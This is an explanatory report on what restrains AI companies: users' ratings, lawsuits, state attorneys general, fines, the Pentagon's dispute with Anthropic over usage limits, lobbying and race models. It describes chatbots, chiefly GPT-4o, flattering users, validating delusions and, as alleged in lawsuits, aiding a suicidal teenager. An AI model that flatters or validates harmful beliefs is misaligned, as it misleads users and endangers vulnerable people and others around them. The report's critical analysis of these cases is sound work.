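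U.S. federal law protects people who report investor fraud to the SEC, and employees get further protection once their company's shares are publicly traded. A public offering would therefore make it safer for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to report a lie told to shareholders. No federal law specifically protects an employee who reports that an AI model is dangerous.

Senator Grassley's office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says his Senate bill would protect current and former AI employees who make disclosures to the federal government. It says restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage them from doing so. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups have backed the bill. It has six cosponsors, according to Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*, but only one of them sits on the 23-member committee that has to consider it. The bill has been with that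 committee since 15 May 2025 and does not appear to have had a vote. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

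## Do users make products safer or more harmful?

Users know much less than employees about what happens inside an AI company, but they can influence its products without organizing or even complaining. The company records which answers they like and how often they come back, and uses both to decide how its models should behave.

### How ratings shape a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then adjusts it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score reflects which answers people prefer, which the company learns from paid raters who choose between two answers or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If people reward flattery, training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it should not.

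Training on human ratings can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, proves that training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are over-represented among those with the highest scores. If raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 59% of the time, the odds are about 1.44 to 1. In the usual mathematical model of this training, each unit of training strength multiplies the AI's odds of flattering by 1.44. An AI that initially flattered half the time would do so 59% of the time after one unit, 86% after five and 97% after ten. Scores that reward accuracy can slow or reverse this, so the result depends on how much weight the company gives them relative to raters' preferences.

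People seem to like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. They were also 10% less willing to repair the quarrel, which harms the other person as well as the user.

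The ratings that companies train on may show a weaker preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded 41,783 examples from three collections in which people chose between answers. People more often chose the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But when users made moral claims that were wrong, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In the collection that sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, people favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Companies therefore have a good deal of control over this pressure, because they choose whom to ask and how much their answers count.

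### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The company A/B tested several versions on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt wrong and was too eager to validate people, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

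OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new score in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had built one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Managers put good results from users ahead of the doubts of a few expert testers, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call".

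The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though it admitted having discussed the risk for some time. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's public account made the warning sound vaguer than it was. Still, the release itself looks more like a mistake than misconduct, because people can dislike a chatbot's tone without knowing that it will hurt someone.

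Users who had not taken part in the test complained at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, three days after the release. But the rollback restored a version from late March, one of the last couple of updates, which Altman had described as too sycophantic. User complaints led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery quickly, but a milder kind remained.

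### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. They protested, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Fortune, 2026).

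The protests also affected later models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and a choice of personalities, restoring much of what the protesters missed about GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite new protests, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Some of these users relied on GPT-4o for creative work, and most people who like a friendly chatbot probably come to no harm. An adult's preference for a warm model deserves some respect, even if a psychiatrist would choose a cooler one. But the company also has a commercial reason to prefer the warmer model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more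 daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. If all of them had left, the loss would have equaled about a seventieth of the growth that the memo asked for. Vulnerable users are too few to influence the company by leaving, even when hundreds of thousands of them are at risk.

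### What the families allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a note. They blame a design that put engagement, meaning how much people use the product, ahead of safety. OpenAI released the flattering update two weeks after he died, so it cannot have contributed, but the March version was already in use.

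The parents also allege that Altman moved up the deadline for GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. Both complaints quote an employee who said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

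The "squeezed" tests were largely about catastrophic risks, and more time for them might not have revealed how the model treated a suicidal teenager. The Raines' complaint includes a more relevant comparison. GPT-4o answered safely 100% of the time when OpenAI tested it with single questions about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of the time in a later test that used conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Whether this was misconduct depends on when managers learned of the weakness, which is not yet clear from the public record.

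Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. She told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests show that OpenAI had early notice of the general danger, but they don't show that the managers who launched GPT-4o knew of this particular flaw.

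The Raines have also sued up to ten investors, whom they accuse of pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o early. They have not identified any of these investors, so the accusation is not yet evidence that shareholders shortened the tests. If the court forces OpenAI to release its documents, those could provide such evidence or show that the pressure came from managers.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI told the court that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the conversations contain, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and later give dangerous help.

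### What the courts have decided

California has combined twelve product liability cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the eight that lawyers described in their request to combine the cases. Five of these involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The order combining the cases does not address whether the claims are true, and the families were still pursuing them in court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

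Some of the victims never chose to use the product. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers in state court, but only because the two cases differ enough (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Survivors and families of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, which asked a court in November 2026 to dismiss their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

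No court appears to have found OpenAI liable for a death. Judges have yet to decide whether a chatbot is a service, as OpenAI calls ChatGPT, or a product, which would make it easier to sue over its design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with free speech and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what others post. A similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, settled before the court ruled on the merits.

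The nearest precedent is a social media case in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child through the design of their platforms and awarded millions of dollars in damages. In June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The verdict suggests that juries may hold a company responsible for a design that keeps people using its product, but it is not evidence about what ChatGPT did.

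### The states step in

State attorneys general can act for users who would never sue. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that in December 2025, 42 of them wrote to the main AI companies demanding better safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" answers. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 opened an investigation of OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York demanded documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and coming back, how it treats minors and what it does with health data. The documents could show whether managers knew that a feature that increased use was also hurting people. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

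Florida sued that month. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. The eight states share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the suits should not be counted as eight independent findings.

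The states' main claim may be easier to prove than the families' because, under consumer protection law, a state generally has to show that a company misled people, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. It is also the claim closest to misconduct, because it is about deception. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and that no court has established the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

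### Have parents or business customers changed a product?

Parents have probably had the most effect. After the Raines sued OpenAI, the company announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and warn them if a child may be in distress. It later introduced a system to estimate users' ages and, in August 2026, a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Some of this work may have begun before the suit, but the parental controls followed it so closely that publicity and the threat of damages must have had some influence.

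Parents' campaigns for new laws have achieved less. After California's governor vetoed a child-safety bill on chatbots in October 2025, the founder of Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI introduced a rival measure. The two sides then agreed on a compromise, but later put it on hold to negotiate with legislators. OpenAI also pledged $10 million to a coalition of parents' and children's groups that supported the effort. Some of the groups said they had not known OpenAI was involved, and at least two left.

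Business customers are better placed than parents to demand proof that a model is safe. They have lawyers and large contracts, and they may have to compensate clients whom a chatbot misleads. Many routinely ask software suppliers for independent security audits. But no developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or changed a model because a business customer asked for evidence that it was safe. Such requests may succeed in private negotiations, and they are likely to concern leaks and errors that would cost the customer money rather than accidents that would hurt strangers.

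In an early dispute, a business customer pressed OpenAI to be less cautious. Replika, an app for creating AI companions, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Four years later, under pressure from users who found GPT-5 cold, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

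### Harm that users cannot see

Users were able to force OpenAI to withdraw the April update because anyone could recognize the flattery in a single answer and complain within a minute. Dependence is harder to notice. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them. But a company that measures success by how often people return would count its heaviest users as its most satisfied customers. The fear of losing users' trust gives such a company little reason to change, because flattery made people trust the chatbot more in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

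Users have still less reason to object when somebody else bears the harm. Suzanne Adams could not protect herself by cancelling her son's account, and the people in sexualized images made with xAI's Grok were not the customers who requested them. In the earlier example of the two-week testing delay, most users would probably welcome it if the company skipped the tests and released the new model sooner. They could not see the risk, which would fall mostly on other people.

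## Do governments restrain AI companies or press them to drop safeguards?

Third parties harmed by an AI product depend mostly on governments to restrain the company that made it. Governments write the rules and investigate breaches, but they also buy the products and want their own country's industry to lead. These aims conflicted in the United States in 2026, when the military cut off Anthropic for refusing to give up two limits on the use of its models.

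### What a fine does to the company's sums

A company's expected fine for breaking a rule is the size of the fine times the chance of paying it. In the testing example, skipping two weeks of tests saves the company $40 million. If a $100 million fine has a one in four chance of being imposed, the expected fine is $25 million, so the company still skips the tests. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected fine is $50 million, and running the tests becomes cheaper than skipping them.

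Three laws matter most for the main developers.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | When it applies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
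| EU AI Act (rules for the most powerful general-purpose models) | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The largest EU fine based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion would be about $138 million. The expected fine would exceed the $40 million saving if the chance of paying it were above 29%. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is less than two hours of that revenue.

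The EU's maximum fine also rises with a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue passed $33 billion in 2026, which would allow a fine of about $1 billion, and a 4% chance of paying that would be enough to outweigh a saving of $40 million. A larger company would lose more sales by waiting, so the saving would be larger too, but a maximum set as a percentage of revenue would rise with it, unlike a fixed sum.

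These are maximum fines, and the chance of paying one is probably low. The European Commission must show that a developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. Regulators must also learn about the breach, so whistleblower protection matters, and it was a bad sign that the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold. An investigation can raise the chance of a fine, and it can drive away customers even if no fine follows.

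Governments can also stop a product, which may cost a company far more than a fine. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because US authorities had national security concerns. The government let selected users return to Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted the rest of the ban on 30 June. The halt lasted longer than the testing delay in the example, so a government can impose such a delay when it considers the danger serious enough.

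### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without human control.

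That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations, based largely on emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

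Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, so restricting surveillance to what is "lawful" might permit a great deal. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its spokesman also said it had no interest in the two things Anthropic feared, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the dispute was more about who should decide than about any planned use.

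The Pentagon also had the practical worry that a refusal by Claude, which Anthropic trains to decline some tasks, could lead to deaths during an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, which no commander would want to do during a battle. He added that after an overseas operation in January, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military had used Claude. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports that Anthropic gave the court.

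There is limited evidence for this worry. An earlier refusal by Claude occurred at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The executive made the remark to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Anthropic also could not see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the military had it. The two limits were promises in a contract, and the contract itself could not physically stop a commander from ignoring them.

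### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he threatened either to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. The first threat implied that Claude endangered national security, although the second implied that it was essential to national security.

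Amodei answered publicly on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He did not oppose military work in general, and wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to put its models on the government's classified networks.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

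Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over a hundred business customers had asked what the ban meant for them. Anthropic had reason to stress the damage, but even $2 billion would be about 2,000 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. The government, as a customer that could influence other customers, therefore had far more financial power over Anthropic than California had as a regulator.

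Anthropic avoided the worst outcome. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures while the case continued, and in November the company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. This does not show that the threat was empty, because the court's order protected the company for most of the year.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two laws. In August Lin ruled in its favour under the first law. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had denied it a fair chance to respond first, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

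In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Joel Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief on the government's side.

The federal appeals court in Washington accepted much of that argument under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Claude would not perform as needed. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whereas the first covers sabotage by an "adversary". The majority counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulation, even though it accepted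 that Anthropic had "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance", which supports Lin's reading of the wider ban. The appeals court's reading is more plausible for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems, since the Pentagon had demanded the same term from every AI supplier.

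The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

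The Pentagon finished removing Claude from its systems in October. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can forbid its contractors to use Claude in work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who rely on Claude for government work still face legal risk.

### What OpenAI accepted

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, as his staff had wanted. In a statement on 2 March 2026, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

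The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the other protections OpenAI relies on. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates its own safety system, including software that checks for forbidden uses. This gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic, which had stricter written limits but no means of checking whether the military respected them.

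Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash*, OpenAI later amended the contract to explicitly prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and to require a separate agreement for any use by the National Security Agency. The amendment suggests that the critics had found a real gap, and public criticism seems to have led to a safeguard missing from the deal the Pentagon first agreed to.

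OpenAI did not commit misconduct by openly accepting the Pentagon's terms, whatever one thinks of them. It would have done so if its managers told the public that the contract ruled out certain uses when they knew it allowed them. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because OpenAI offered no proof that the limits would hold, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out.

### Conviction or corporate form?

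In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI had the most elaborate structure for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist the government. He says Anthropic had a less elaborate one and did resist, because its leader was willing to risk the company. He concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

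This argument is partly persuasive. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but a contract to supply an existing model may not involve a release. This seems a good example of Goldblatt's claim that OpenAI's safeguards "fire on the wrong triggers".

But a comparison of two companies is not enough to determine which of their many differences mattered. They were also negotiating different contracts. Anthropic was defending limits the Pentagon had accepted for almost two years, while OpenAI was negotiating new terms with a government that was punishing its rival. OpenAI also sought limits, though in a different form, so it is too simple to call Anthropic firm and OpenAI compliant.

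Goldblatt also has no separate measure of conviction. If the only evidence that Amodei had more conviction is that he refused, conviction cannot explain why he refused. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse, since its reputation for caution helps it attract staff and customers. Its structure may have helped him act on his convictions. Outside investors could not replace a majority of Anthropic's directors in February 2026, so they could not have forced him to accept the Pentagon's terms by threatening to vote out the board.

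### How companies press governments

Companies also spend money to shape the rules. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Such spending can pay off. Suppose a proposed law would force a company to run the two weeks of tests on four models a year, at a cost of $40 million per model, or $160 million a year. Spending $20 million to oppose the law would pay for itself within a year if it lowered the chance of the law passing by 12.5 percentage points.

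The largest fight has been over whether federal law should override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants lighter regulation and faster development, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

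Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026, the month of its dispute with the Pentagon, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports transparency rules for AI developers and opposes overriding state laws. Amodei gave another $1 million. By October the group had spent $23.3 million on primary elections and $1.1 million on general elections, supporting candidates of both parties. It spent the most in support of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act ($13.2 million), and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 ($3.5 million). Anthropic said the group could not use its donation for election advertisements, but a donation that covers other costs frees more of the group's remaining money for advertising.

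A developer that pays to support regulation may be restraining itself along with its rivals, or it may be seeking rules that it already meets and that smaller competitors would find expensive. In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of the latter. The accusation is weaker for SB 53, which applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

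The industry's campaign groups had a larger budget than the pro-safety groups in November's elections. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures. Both sides' records are hard to interpret because groups often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, could now pass stricter rules, but those rules would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Until stricter rules become law, federal restraint of the main developers rests largely on existing law and voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord that promises outside auditors.

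## Would a well-governed company still be pushed by its rivals?

A voluntary commitment costs more to keep when rivals have not made the same one, so competition can lead a company to cut corners even if all its owners and directors want safe AI.

### A race between two careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses how safe to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins the race, so more precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

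A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model has no investors, and nobody in it wants a disaster.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or the other is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Once both are at 0.9, each wins half the time again and expects only 0.45, but each can still gain by cutting a little more.

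Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so it would not gain from the cut. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had with complete safety.

The general rule comes from comparing the gain and the harm from a tiny cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a chance *ε* of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the harm are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

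The result is very sensitive to these quantities. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster disappears. With five teams and *e* = 1, it is 80%. For the two hostile teams, the risk also disappears if *µ* is 2, because skill then matters so much more than haste that skimping on safety gains too little. At *µ* = 1, the risk for those two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader with a close rival could lose its lead by taking many precautions.

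The 50% is the result of a simplified model, not a forecast. The model assumes one race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down and no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless one. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and a company that is behind can catch up. But the model shows that a company's motives matter less than one might hope. In the model, better governance reduces the danger only if it lowers enmity, which need not come from greed. Founders who believe that only their own company can be trusted with powerful AI have a high *e*, even if they own no shares.

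### What would make rivals cooperate?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat pressure from rivals as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argue that a company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rivals to cooperate and on what it gets in each of the four possible outcomes, where both sides cooperate, only the company does, only its rivals do, or neither does.

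Suppose two companies face the decision about the two-week testing delay at the same time. A company that waits alone loses $50 million, of which $30 million is business that its rival wins. Suppose also that each board counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as a third of a dollar of its own company's losses. Each company's tests spare outsiders $90 million of expected harm, so each board values its own company's tests at $30 million and its rival's tests at the same amount. The table gives the result for one company, in millions of dollars, compared with neither company testing.

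| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +50 | −10 |
| Company skips the tests | +60 | 0 |

If both test, for example, the company loses $20 million of sales, saves $10 million in expected payments and values the two sets of tests at $60 million, for a net gain of $50 million. But it does $10 million better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip and gain nothing, although both boards would prefer that both tested.

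A board that valued a dollar of harm to outsiders at more than about 44 cents would test even if its rivals did not, while a board that valued it at less than about 6 cents would not want to delay even if its rivals did too. Rivalry causes harm between these two values, where directors care enough about safety to want a joint delay but not enough to bear the cost alone.

An expected fine of $15 million for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Customers could also help. Suppose a company loses $20 million of business if it skips the tests while its rival runs them, because buyers can see the difference. Skipping then brings $40 million instead of $60 million when the rival tests, so the company should test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Its choice then depends on whether it trusts its rival to test, and a company can earn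 that trust by letting others see what it does.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but they studied information about capability. Publishing how strong a new model is may speed up a race, while publishing proof of completed safety tests may slow it.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation and liability make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Self-regulation without such backing has a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because a government regulator can penalize nuclear operators.

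An offer to slow down together, like Altman's in September 2026, is hard to check from outside. Askell and colleagues also point out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. This may matter under competition law, because an agreement to run the same tests restricts competition less than an agreement to stop building models.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

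Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, is the best-documented case of a company changing a safety promise because of its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

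| | Old policy, May 2025 | New policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Pause training if a new model reaches a level that needs stronger security than Anthropic has | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained |
| If rivals are careful | The same duty to pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match those of its close rivals |
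| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Keep existing safeguards, with no promise to delay |

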